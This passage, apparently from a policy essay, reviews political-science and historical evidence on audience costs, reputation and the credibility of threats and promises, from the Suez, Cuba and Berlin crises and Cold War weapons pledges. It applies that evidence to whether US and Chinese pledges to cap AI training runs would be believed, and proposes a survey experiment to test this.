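Cebul and colleagues' respondents were mildly sceptical of China's promise when China had made further demands on Vietnam after an agreement, rating the promise at 1.72 on the 0–4 scale. When China had kept the agreement, they rated the promise at 2.06, roughly the midpoint. The kept agreement also made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand, which is evidence that a believed promise can help a threat succeed.

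Military strength had the opposite effect on promises. Respondents trusted a stronger China less, because a state that can easily win a confrontation can easily make another demand. A country that leads in AI faces the same problem, which is a milder form of Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem. The effect on promises was only about half as large as the effect on threats, so extra power still made China better at getting its way in this scenario.

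When China broke its bargain with Vietnam in the experiment, respondents learned both that it had gone back on its word and that it was acting aggressively, and either could have reduced their trust.

In a May 2024 survey, 1,515 American adults read that, at some point in the 2030s, either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup during a conflict between the two over the islands and Taiwan. Half were also told that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, either China's promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's military restraint since the Second World War. Respondents then rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

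Learning of the broken commitment lowered Americans' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points, and the share who were likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the score fell by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Americans thus penalised a rival more heavily than an ally for the same conduct. Washington and Beijing would judge each other's AI pledges as rivals, so each could expect the heavier penalty for breaking one.

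The results were weaker when the survey asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, wanted their government to work with the country, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of these measures. Respondents remained willing to cooperate with a country whose word they doubted. This is fairly encouraging for AI, since a limit with inspections requires cooperation from both sides but very little trust.

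The survey shows that breaking a commitment brings a penalty afterwards. It doesn't show that a rival would foresee this penalty and therefore believe the promise, which a tied-hands signal requires.

Observers may also discount gestures of restraint because they give more weight to signs of hostility. *Quick on the Draw* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials share this bias, an American cap on training runs would have to be very strict to persuade them, while one leaked report of a secret run could cancel its effect.

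The only one of these experiments with a Chinese sample found a similar asymmetry. Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China. In both countries, news that a trading partner had broken its promises affected people's views more than news that it had kept them, and it made the partner seem much less trustworthy. The results were largely the same whichever country the partner was.

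Schweinberger also found that accusations about military affairs and human rights reduced support for trade, while a partner's record on the environment and culture mattered less. People apparently carry distrust from one issue to another, so Chinese citizens might judge an American promise on AI partly by what Washington has done about tariffs or Taiwan. Even a perfect record on AI safety might not make the promise believable.

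These findings on promises probably apply to AI better than those on resolve. Researchers have found that broken commitments reduce trust in disputes over islands, arms and trade, and in both China and the United States. The findings on resolve come from military crises in which a state says what it will do to others. No respondent in these experiments read about a government that said it feared a technology it was building.

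### An experiment on fear of AI

A direct test would need Chinese respondents, and Schweinberger's survey shows that researchers can run matching experiments in both countries. Participants in each country would read about the other's government. Asking people in China about the American government's resolve would also be less sensitive than asking about their own government's.

Each respondent would read that the two countries are negotiating a ceiling on AI training runs, and that the other government has said it will race if the talks fail and stop if they succeed. Its leader would then do one of three things in public:

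- make no comment on the dangers of AI
- dismiss them as exaggerated
- warn that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone

Half the respondents in each group would also read that the government had already capped its own training runs and admitted foreign inspectors. All six versions would state that the other country was slightly ahead in AI and would stay ahead. Without that sentence, respondents might guess that a worried or restrained government was losing, and the experiment would again fail to separate resolve from capability.

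Respondents would then rate, on the same 0–4 scale, how likely the other government was to race if the talks failed, to stop if they succeeded, to sabotage a foreign AI project that was slipping out of control, and to fight over Taiwan. If the weakness position is right, the warning should lower the rating for racing. If it lowers the Taiwan rating too, respondents are reading fear of AI as general timidity. If the sincerity position is right, the cap should raise the rating for stopping, and the warning alone should do little. The warning should raise the rating for sabotage if respondents understand the fear as specific to AI.

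Respondents should also say how dangerous they themselves think AI is. If a warning frightened them too, neither side would be more willing than the other to run the risk, and researchers could not detect this from the averages without measuring respondents' own fear. In a second stage, borrowed from Takei, Moon and Imada, respondents would learn that the government had broken its cap, then estimate how its citizens would react and say whether they themselves would believe its next promise.

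The researchers would need about 392 people per version, or 2,352 per country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. That sample could detect an effect as large as the one a kept bargain had on belief in China's promises. Comparing everybody who read the warning with everybody who read no comment would detect effects as small as about 0.14 standard deviations.

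Ordinary citizens don't negotiate AI treaties, so researchers should also run a smaller version of the experiment with former officials and military officers, some of them deliberating in groups. Such samples are usually too small to detect modest effects, but they could show whether experts lean in the opposite direction from the public. Another group of Americans would read the version about their own government and predict how Chinese respondents had answered. If they expected the cap to reassure people in China and it did not, the researchers would have found Quek's gap for AI.

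## Studies of past crises and of reputation

Respondents in a survey experiment have nothing at stake, so political scientists and historians have also studied the records of real crises. They examined whether leaders feared punishment for empty threats, whether rivals counted on that fear, and whether states that backed down suffered for it later. Nearly all of these crises involved threats of force, and none involved a promise to limit a technology, so they are better evidence on whether fear weakens threats than on whether binding commitments strengthen promises.

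### Why the largest penalties rarely appear

In a 2001 article, Kenneth Schultz described a selection effect that explains why historians see few leaders back down and incur audience costs. When these costs are heavy, leaders are less likely to bluff, targets are less likely to resist threats, and leaders are more likely to fight if targets do resist.

Suppose a bluff has a 60 per cent chance of working, and success is worth 10 to the leader. If the bluff fails, the leader backs down and incurs an audience cost. The expected value of bluffing is 0.6 × 10 minus 0.4 times that cost, so a leader will bluff only if the cost is below 15. If audience costs are spread evenly between 0 and 30 across leaders, they average 15 overall but only 7.5 among leaders who bluff. A historian who studied only failed bluffs would therefore underestimate the average audience cost by half.

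Broken AI pledges would mislead observers in the same way. A president who expected voters to be furious if he dropped a cap on AI training would either keep the cap or never announce one, so the caps that presidents announced and then dropped would tend to be the ones voters cared about least.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) think this argument goes too far. A public threat convinces a rival only if the leader runs some risk of punishment, and leaders do sometimes get caught bluffing. As Schultz himself suggested, historians can also read what leaders said in private to see whether they worried about punishment and whether their rivals took it into account.

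### Four crises with public threats

Snyder and Borghard looked at the crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and selected those that audience cost theory should most easily explain. Their ideal case was a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case of this.

The plainest ultimatum came in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade. They then gave the Israeli and Egyptian armies twelve hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal. Nasser refused. British and French forces bombed Egyptian airfields and landed at the northern end of the canal, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and within days Britain and France declared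 a ceasefire.

Voters didn't punish either prime minister. In September 1956, 49 per cent of Britons opposed sending Egypt an ultimatum and 34 per cent supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Guy Mollet rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent the following March. People in both countries had been reluctant to use force, and they approved of the retreat more than the threat.

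Suez also offers some support for the weakness position. According to an adviser's memoir, Nasser had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war, but cancelled the plan after seeing films of a large anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square. Snyder and Borghard take this as support for Schultz's theory, in which a democracy's threats are believable when the opposition party backs them. By that reasoning, Beijing might learn more from a divided Congress, or from polls in which Americans value safety rules over leading in AI, than from a president's speech.

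But visible reluctance at home does not always undermine a threat. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954–55, President Eisenhower said that the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons to defend them. After an outcry in America and abroad, Eisenhower softened his position, but China still eventually backed down. The difference may simply be power, since China had no nuclear weapons, while Britain could not protect its currency through a short war.

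The Iran hostage crisis did hurt President Jimmy Carter politically. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and at first the crisis raised Carter's approval rating from 32 to 61 per cent. By March 1980, 60 per cent of Americans wanted stronger action. Carter threatened military action in April, a week before sending a rescue mission that failed, and lost the election in November. Snyder and Borghard read newspaper coverage of the whole crisis and found no direct complaint that he had done less than he threatened. Voters thought Carter was too soft and not very competent, a view they had begun to form before the April threat.

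Carter warned Tehran, partly in private, of grave consequences if Iran harmed the hostages or put them on trial. Iran did neither, so these threats seem to have worked, but demands that it release the hostages failed. Scholars call a threat compellent, rather than deterrent, if it tells a state to stop or undo something. If AI is similar, threats should more easily keep a rival from starting a dangerous training run than make it shut down a programme already under way.

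### How Nehru lost room to compromise

Before the 1962 war between China and India, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru seemed to make it hard for India to compromise. In September 1959, during a dispute over a remote stretch of the border, he published the two countries' diplomatic correspondence, and Indians were furious with China. When the idea of a territorial swap came up, Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he agreed to it.

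Snyder and Borghard don't count this as an audience cost, because Indians objected to making concessions to a country they saw as an aggressor, and few worried about whether Nehru kept his word. They also argue that public anger didn't force Nehru into risky moves. He took the hard line willingly, and ordered troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest in the dispute had died down.

Slantchev's *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* draws the opposite lesson from the same war. Nehru had negotiated in secret for years until the opposition forced the government to publish the letters. The outcry then made the government refuse concessions, and a dispute that the two countries might have settled privately became impossible to settle. Slantchev argues that this can happen even if voters don't care about consistency. A leader can persuade the public that a firm policy is necessary,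 and then suffer for abandoning it because the public has come to want it.

Slantchev's version matters for AI because public warnings can shape opinion. If a government spent years warning citizens that uncontrolled AI could kill them, voters might resist lifting a training cap even if they did not care about consistency. In the earlier example, the president lost 22 points for dropping a cap, and 15 of those points reflected opposition to having no cap. A campaign of warnings would mainly increase that part. Warnings could then make a promise more believable than cheap talk would.

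The Indian case also shows how fragile the mechanism is. Indians supported Nehru's line partly because they heard no other assessment, and they assumed that India would win a war. Americans hear many competing assessments of AI, including from officials who want to race. A new president could persuade voters of the opposite.

China doesn't seem to have understood the pressure on Nehru. Snyder and Borghard cite research on a 1959 Politburo meeting, concluding that Mao Zedong, who was unfamiliar with pluralist democracy, took criticism in the Indian press as evidence that the Indian government supported Tibetan rebels. The Chinese experts who treated the AI company heads and American officials as carrying out one policy made a similar assumption in 2026. For domestic opinion to make a president's AI promise believable in Beijing, the president would first have to show Beijing that the opinion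 was independent of the government.

### Leaders who kept a way out

In September 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were discovered, Kennedy regretted the warning and told advisers that doing nothing after it would increase the risks. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, which could mean a blockade or closer surveillance, so Kennedy had more options than the public warning suggested.

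*Conflict among Nations*, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's study of twentieth-century crises, found no threat that created a commitment the state did not already have. Governments usually spoke of grave consequences without saying what, when or where. They rarely gave clear ultimatums unless they already intended to fight. Vagueness let them find out how much the other side would risk without having to go to war if it stood firm. They could also back down later by saying that the opponent's act was not the kind they had meant, or that a smaller response had carried out the threat.

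If governments treat promises as they treat threats, they will prefer vague AI pledges to ones that others can check. Leaders rarely give up their flexibility, so a checkable pledge would be better evidence of a government's intentions, but such pledges are also likely to be rare.

The other side's leader often does not notice the mechanism. Before Kennedy's warning, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Nikita Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause a political explosion in America. Khrushchev went ahead and, according to Snyder and Borghard, consulted no experts on the United States.

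### Trachtenberg's crises and Slantchev's reply

In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers, including the British threat to Russia in 1878, the Anglo-French clash at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898, two crises over Morocco before the First World War, the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis. Slantchev divides Trachtenberg's argument into three claims: democratic leaders avoid commitments that would be hard to back out of, opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and other factors, including military preparations, reports from spies and surprising moves by third countries, better explain how crises end.

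Slantchev replies that the first claim concedes much of the theory, because a leader who works hard to avoid a public commitment must expect to suffer for breaking one. The evidence for the second claim is thin. For 1878, it is essentially one Russian ambassador's advice to his government not to be provoked by warlike British opinion. His career later collapsed when Russians blamed him for the settlement, so he may not have judged the British well. Slantchev finds it odd that Trachtenberg relies on this ambassador but plays down Gromyko's warning in 1962.

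Slantchev also objects to several of the cases. Neither side in the Berlin blockade wanted to risk war, so nobody should expect threats of war to have played a part. In the Iranian crisis of 1945–46, Soviet documents show that Moscow decided to withdraw its troops because it had obtained an oil agreement, and that it made that decision before the public row at the United Nations, so American threats, however credible, weren't the cause. The second Moroccan crisis, in 1911, does fit the theory fairly well. The German foreign secretary stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered badly when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating settlement.

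Slantchev and Trachtenberg agree that British military moves, not British speeches, made France retreat at Fashoda. Slantchev has also written that leaders can hardly use audience costs in practice, so he and Trachtenberg disagree less than their dispute suggests. Neither gives much reason to think that a speech alone will convince a rival.

A public threat can make it harder for both sides to back down, because the target's citizens hear it as well as the threatener's. Shuhei Kurizaki modelled the choice between public and private threats in 2007 and found that leaders may keep a threat private because an opponent will concede more readily if it doesn't have to justify the concession in public. If Washington announced that it would race unless China accepted a limit, Chinese leaders might find it harder to accept one without appearing to submit.

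### Whether democracies threaten more effectively

Statistical studies cover more than a few famous crises. If voters punish leaders for empty threats, states whose leaders face voters should get their way more often, and several early studies reported that they did.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the datasets behind that result and found that they contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. The most commonly used dataset records militarised disputes, including border incidents and seizures of fishing boats. Researchers had often counted a dispute as a success for the state that began it if the other side did not respond with force, even if the first state had made no demand, as when it simply seized a trawler. Downes and Sechser then examined a collection of about 200 compellent threats made between 1918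 and 2001, and found that those from democracies were no more successful than the rest.

The selection effect doesn't easily explain this away. If heavy audience costs stopped democratic leaders from bluffing, the threats they did make should have succeeded more often. But the two can be reconciled if more credible states also attempt harder threats. Suppose a highly credible state makes 50 easy threats, of which 70 per cent succeed, and 50 hard ones, of which 50 per cent succeed. A less credible state makes only easy threats, and 60 per cent succeed. Both states have an overall success rate of 60 per cent, although the first is more credible in any dispute that both would enter.

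*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It estimates audience costs separately for each country, without assuming that democracies have higher ones. It finds that higher costs encourage a state to start disputes, because the state will be committed once the crisis begins, but also discourage others from starting disputes with it. The second effect is larger, so higher audience costs would mean more peace worldwide. These estimates depend on the paper's model of crises, but they take account of crises that never happened, which case studies cannot do.

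Democracy itself may also not be what makes a state's threats credible. Slantchev points out that Fearon's original model did not include regime type, and that Fearon offered the democratic advantage only as a plausible working hypothesis. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats depend on elites who can remove them, and that such regimes can make threats about as credible as those of democracies. The exceptions are mostly rulers who control the security services personally and leave nobody able to organise against them. By the same reasoning, the credibility of a Chinese AI pledge would depend partly on whether senior party officials could still hold Xi Jinping to it, which outsiders find very hard to judge.

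Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that a democracy's threats gain credibility only if the country has both widespread media and a robust opposition. Without them, voters don't learn of a leader's mistakes. The United States has both, but journalists would find it harder to detect a hidden training run than a failure to send troops.

### Speeches, private messages and acts

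Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min's *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019) uses statistical methods to analyse more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave the city. The documents record what Soviet officials said in public and in private, and how the White House judged Soviet resolve. Material actions affected American judgements most, followed by private statements. Public statements had the least effect, because Washington received so many that officials struggled to pick out what mattered.

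This is a problem for the idea that publicity makes a threat believable, since private messages are easy to send and yet counted for more. It is also a problem for the strongest form of the view that public caution weakens credibility. If leaders discount public statements, a president's warning about AI would probably change Beijing's estimate of American resolve only slightly. A ban on large training runs or a rush to build data centres would change it more. If a government warned of catastrophe while doubling its computing power, its rival would learn to ignore the warning.

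However, the Berlin study covers one crisis, one observer and a contest in which troops and walls were visible. Much of what matters in AI happens inside companies, and when actions are hard to see, a rival may have to rely more on words than the White House did.

### Whether rivals remember

The view that public caution weakens a state's credibility relies heavily on the fear that one retreat will lead to another. By this reasoning, a government that gave way on a training cap one year would face demands over chips or Taiwan the next.

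Jonathan Mercer disputes this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), drawing on crises before the First World War. He argues that people attribute behavior they dislike to the other side's character, and behavior they welcome to its circumstances. An adversary that stands firm therefore looks resolute, while one that backs down looks as if circumstances forced it to. As a result, adversaries rarely get a reputation for weakness. Allies can, because an ally's retreat is unwelcome and so is attributed to its character.

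If Mercer is right, American caution on AI would not embolden Beijing much or earn its trust. Chinese leaders would welcome an American training cap but attribute it to circumstances. Allies that relied on the American lead would be the most likely to think worse of Washington. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy saw a similar problem during the Cuban missile crisis, when he warned that the Soviets and NATO were different audiences for any offer to trade away missiles in Turkey.

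Daryl Press reached a related conclusion in a different way in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). Press compared two explanations of how leaders judge a threat. In the first, they look at whether the state kept its word before. In the second, which Press calls the current calculus, they ask whether the state has the power to carry out this threat and enough at stake to want to. Press studied German assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British assessments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

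Khrushchev set the Western powers a deadline over Berlin in 1958, let it pass, and later did the same with a second deadline. Despite this record, Western officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, because they gave more weight to current Soviet power than to the abandoned deadlines.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that studies like these look for the effects of reputation too late. By the time a crisis begins, the challenger has already considered the other side's reputation when deciding whether to start it, so leaders in the middle of a crisis naturally discuss the latest evidence about power and interests. A reputation for weakness should instead affect how often other states issue challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this statistically on a long record of militarised disputes and found that states that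 had backed down faced more challenges afterwards than states that had not.

This is another selection effect, and a good reason not to treat Press's cases as settling the question. The statistical result has its own weakness. States that back down may have less power or weaker interests, in ways that researchers can't fully measure, and would then attract more challenges even if nobody remembered the retreat. Historians can at least check a leader's reasons, but they don't examine all the challenges that statisticians can count.

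Snyder and Borghard mention a small case that shows how both findings could be true. When President Clinton sent ships to restore order in Haiti in 1994, Haitians opposed to the intervention gathered on the dock and shouted "Mogadishu! Mogadishu!", a reference to his withdrawal from Somalia after light casualties. Haiti's leaders still gave in. The earlier retreat may have encouraged people to resist at first, but it didn't outweigh the force Clinton could use.

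Applied to AI, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result would mean that if the United States gave way, it would face extra demands in later years, even if no rival ever said in a meeting that Americans were timid. But their result concerns states that had backed down in disputes, and a government that publishes a warning, or caps its own training before anyone has threatened it, has not done that.

### A reputation for firmness or for honesty

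Robert Jervis distinguished between a state's general reputation and its signalling reputation, which is its reputation for doing what it says it will do. A state can have one without the other. It might often give way but always warn honestly when it will not, or often stand firm but lie about its plans.

In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Anne Sartori argues that ordinary diplomatic statements can be believable even when a state has spent nothing to back them up and would not anger voters by backing down. A state caught bluffing will find it harder to use diplomacy next time, so states save their threats for issues they care about. In 1950, China threatened to take Taiwan and did not. Later that year it warned that it would enter the Korean War if American forces advanced into the north, and then did so. Sartori argues that Washington discounted the warning partly because of the earlier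 bluff.

As Snyder and Borghard note, Sartori doubts that voters have much reason to punish a bluff. If backing down is best for the country, most citizens should want it. In Sartori's account, the penalty comes from other governments. That could make up for the missing audience in the experiments on broken promises, if the state still needs to be believed later.

How much a government's reputation restrains it depends on the future it expects. Suppose being believed is worth 2 units a year in diplomacy, and the government values each year at nine-tenths of the one before. Losing that credibility permanently would forfeit 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18, so the government would not break an AI pledge for a gain of 10 but would for a gain of 100. A leader with only two years left in office and no concern for what follows would lose 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, and so would break the pledge for a gain of 10. A reputation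 for honesty is therefore a better guarantee of modest limits between states that expect to keep dealing with each other than of a promise made just before one of them becomes dominant.

The table shows what a rival would conclude about an AI contest under each account. Its entries extend findings about military crises to AI, and no historical study has tested them.

| What the rival goes by | The state warns of AI catastrophe | The state gives way in a dispute over AI | The state breaks its own AI pledge |
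|---|---|---|---|
| Present power and interests | Matters only if it changes the rival's view of what the state has at stake | No lasting effect | No lasting effect on trust |
| Record of firmness | Little effect by itself | Later threats weaker | Little effect, or looks tougher |
| Record of honesty | Helps if the state then acts as if it meant it | Hurts if the state had threatened to stand firm | Later promises and threats weaker |

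If Press is right, both positions are weaker. Old speeches about AI risk would hardly affect a later crisis over Taiwan, but a broken AI pledge would hardly affect the next negotiation either, so a state would have little reputation to stake on its promise. Caution would still matter in two ways. If a limit made the United States lose its technical lead, rivals would see it as less powerful, which is the capability complaint. And a warning might persuade a rival that Washington now has more to lose from an AI race, which is an interest in Press's theory. Press's cases show that leaders discount what a state did in the past, but not that they ignore good evidence about what it wants now.

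If reputation does matter, it makes a great difference whether the reputation is for firmness or for honesty. Backing down in public, for example by dropping a demand for inspections after a rival refuses, does the most damage to a reputation for firmness, while a reputation for honesty suffers most when a government threatens to race but is too frightened to do so. A government that admits its fear and makes no such threat keeps its word and can be believed on other matters, as the United States was over Berlin after admitting that it would not fight for Czechoslovakia.

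In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2021), Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler review newer work on reputation and shift the question from whether it matters to when and for whom. Observers differ in what they notice, and they may attach a reputation to a leader or to the whole country. This distinction is especially relevant to AI pledges because American presidents change every four or eight years, while Xi has ruled for well over a decade. If Beijing judged each president separately, a broken pledge might do little harm to the next president's credibility, but a kept one would also do little to improve it.

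## Cold War leaders who warned of catastrophe or bound themselves

Most of the crises scholars have used to study credibility involved threats of force. A few Cold War leaders did something closer to what a government worried about AI might do. They publicly warned that a weapon could destroy civilisation, or gave up part of their own programme, while competing with a rival over the same technology. Historians can now read some of what the rival's officials wrote at the time.

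### Malenkov's warning

On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in an election speech that a war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. Communist doctrine held that such a war would destroy only capitalism. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok (Cold War International History Project Bulletin, 1994) think Malenkov probably knew of the argument in a secret paper by Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and three other physicists before he spoke. The physicists warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life on Earth impossible.

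By the logic of critical risk, Malenkov had told Western governments that they could push the Soviet Union harder. NATO officials assessed the speech within five weeks, before he retreated from it, in *Report on Trends and Implications of Soviet Policy* (1954). They suggested that Malenkov might want to describe atomic war more realistically to the Soviet people, or might really be addressing Western Europe. A Soviet diplomatic note of 31 March had described the same dangers, and the officials thought Moscow might genuinely share the world's fear. They added that a ban on nuclear weapons would also favour the side with the larger conventional forces and slow Western work on the hydrogen bomb. They saw no "softening" on any substantive issue and did not suggest that Moscow would now give way more easily.

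The Soviet physicists were just as suspicious of Western warnings. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations how dangerous nuclear weapons were and proposed that the nuclear powers pool material for peaceful use. Kurchatov and his colleagues were at least as frightened as Eisenhower, but they wrote that the proposal was meant to disorient world opinion.

Malenkov's colleagues reacted much more strongly than NATO did. Khrushchev and Molotov attacked him at a Central Committee meeting in April 1954, and later that month he said that any atomic aggressor would be crushed with the same weapons. The attack resumed when the Central Committee voted to remove him as premier. In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a transcript from 31 January, Khrushchev said that Malenkov lacked backbone. Khrushchev recalled fearing in the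 spring of 1953 that Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender" if he met Winston Churchill. This is very close to the weakness position, but Khrushchev was judging Malenkov's character, and his fear dated from almost a year before the speech.

Khrushchev had a different complaint about the speech itself. In the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), he said that talk of the end of civilisation would "demobilize people", that enemies abroad had seized on it, and that friendly communists had started repeating it. Molotov asked why anyone would build socialism if everybody was going to die. They feared the warning would weaken their own side's will to compete, which could happen even if the rival drew no conclusions from it. A government that tells its engineers and allies that advanced AI may kill everyone runs a similar risk.

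When the party newspaper *Pravda* denounced Malenkov's idea in March 1955, the American embassy in Moscow suggested that the motive might be a "fear of betraying weakness", according to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1955). In NATO's *Communist Statements on Atomic Warfare* (1955), the French delegation, which was not speaking for its government, argued that Moscow's tough words were a sign of weakness, because it hardened its language precisely when it was weak or had suffered a defeat.

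Tough words also misled NATO about Soviet policy. In the spring of 1955 NATO officials expected a harder line from Khrushchev, with no concessions even on minor points, but on 15 May the Soviet Union signed the treaty that ended its occupation of eastern Austria.

The evidence therefore shows that Malenkov's colleagues feared the West would see weakness, but contains no sign that the West did see it. That evidence is only a handful of documents, and an official who saw weakness may have said so in others. The speech was also one of several charges against Malenkov, along with his friendship with the executed police chief Lavrenti Beria and his handling of agriculture.

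Khrushchev soon adopted the view he had condemned. At the Geneva summit in July 1955 his defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, agreed with Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs had made war senseless. In 1956 the party dropped its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Yet understanding the danger did not stop Khrushchev from making threats. During the Suez crisis that November, Moscow reminded Britain and France that Soviet rockets could reach them, and Khrushchev went on to provoke crises over Berlin and Cuba.

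### Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up these weapons whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

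Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. His advisers doubted that such weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and he told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The country had given up the capability without weakening its resolve or its threat to retaliate.

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. The resulting convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

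The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed weapons in secret. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In the earlier example of who would sign a limit, a state that plans to race doesn't sign because it would lose 14 by doing so. A state that planned to cheat on the convention lost almost nothing by signing, so a signature did not show whether a state meant to comply.

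There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders took Nixon's decision as weakness, but some of them didn't believe it. In a history of the Soviet programme summarised in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because they thought the United States was doing the same. American intelligence may have caused this by spreading false stories of a secret programme while the government was destroying its biological weapons.

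An AI pledge could fail in the same way. American agencies might plant stories about a secret training project to make China waste money, and so discredit a real American cap. Inspectors could have helped Washington as much as Moscow, because a state cannot prove it is keeping a pledge if nobody can check.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

Nuclear testing did harm even in peacetime. In 1957, at Kurchatov's suggestion, the physicist Andrei Sakharov studied the long-term effects of radiation from nuclear explosions. He estimated that each megaton might eventually claim up to 10,000 victims over several thousand years. Khrushchev personally approved the publication of Sakharov's articles, and one version appeared abroad in several languages. Publishing them spread a real scientific concern and was also useful propaganda.

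On 31 March 1958 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little and embarrassed Washington. American officials treated the announcement mainly as a propaganda problem, but the propaganda was effective. In August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn and carried out its last explosion of the year on 3 November. After that the two superpowers and Britain all stopped.

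Neither superpower tested nuclear weapons for almost three years, although no treaty required them to stop. Each government could detect large atmospheric explosions from a distance, but treaty talks stalled over small underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, and over how many inspections to allow. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and the pause continued after that.

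In July 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his scientists that nuclear testing would resume. When Sakharov objected, Khrushchev replied that a leader who listened to people like Sakharov would be a "jellyfish". Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and resumed testing two days later. On 30 October it tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. By Sakharov's estimate, that explosion alone could have claimed as many as 500,000 victims. Khrushchev had approved the publication of the research behind that estimate, but he gave more weight to looking strong.

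The reaction abroad was severe. TIME described protests and official dismay from Norway to Japan, and even anti-nuclear groups that usually criticised Washington turned on Moscow. This was an audience cost. Khrushchev must have expected some of this reaction, but it did not stop him.

The United States resumed underground testing within weeks. In March 1962 President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing its tests in secret while negotiating, and vowed never again to offer an uninspected moratorium. But in a speech at American University in June 1963, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and warned that a nuclear war would destroy everything both sides had built. The Soviet press printed the speech, and Khrushchev praised it to an American envoy. On 5 August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests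 everywhere except underground.

Kennedy's reversal is easier to understand if he distrusted only promises he could not check. The new offer covered the tests that were easiest to detect, and it lapsed if the other side broke it. He made it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which he had shown that he would risk war. A leader without that record might have found it harder to combine a warning with an offer of restraint.

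### Gorbachev's costly restraint

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987.

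Washington largely dismissed Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. American officials said that the Soviet Union had sped up its testing beforehand, as it had before the 1958 halt, and that nobody could verify a full ban. In 1986 Gorbachev let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic monitors near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the objection about verification. But the Reagan administration also wanted to test new warheads, so it might have refused to join the halt even if it had been sure that Gorbachev was sincere. When a rival doesn't reciprocate, then, it hasn't necessarily misread the signal.

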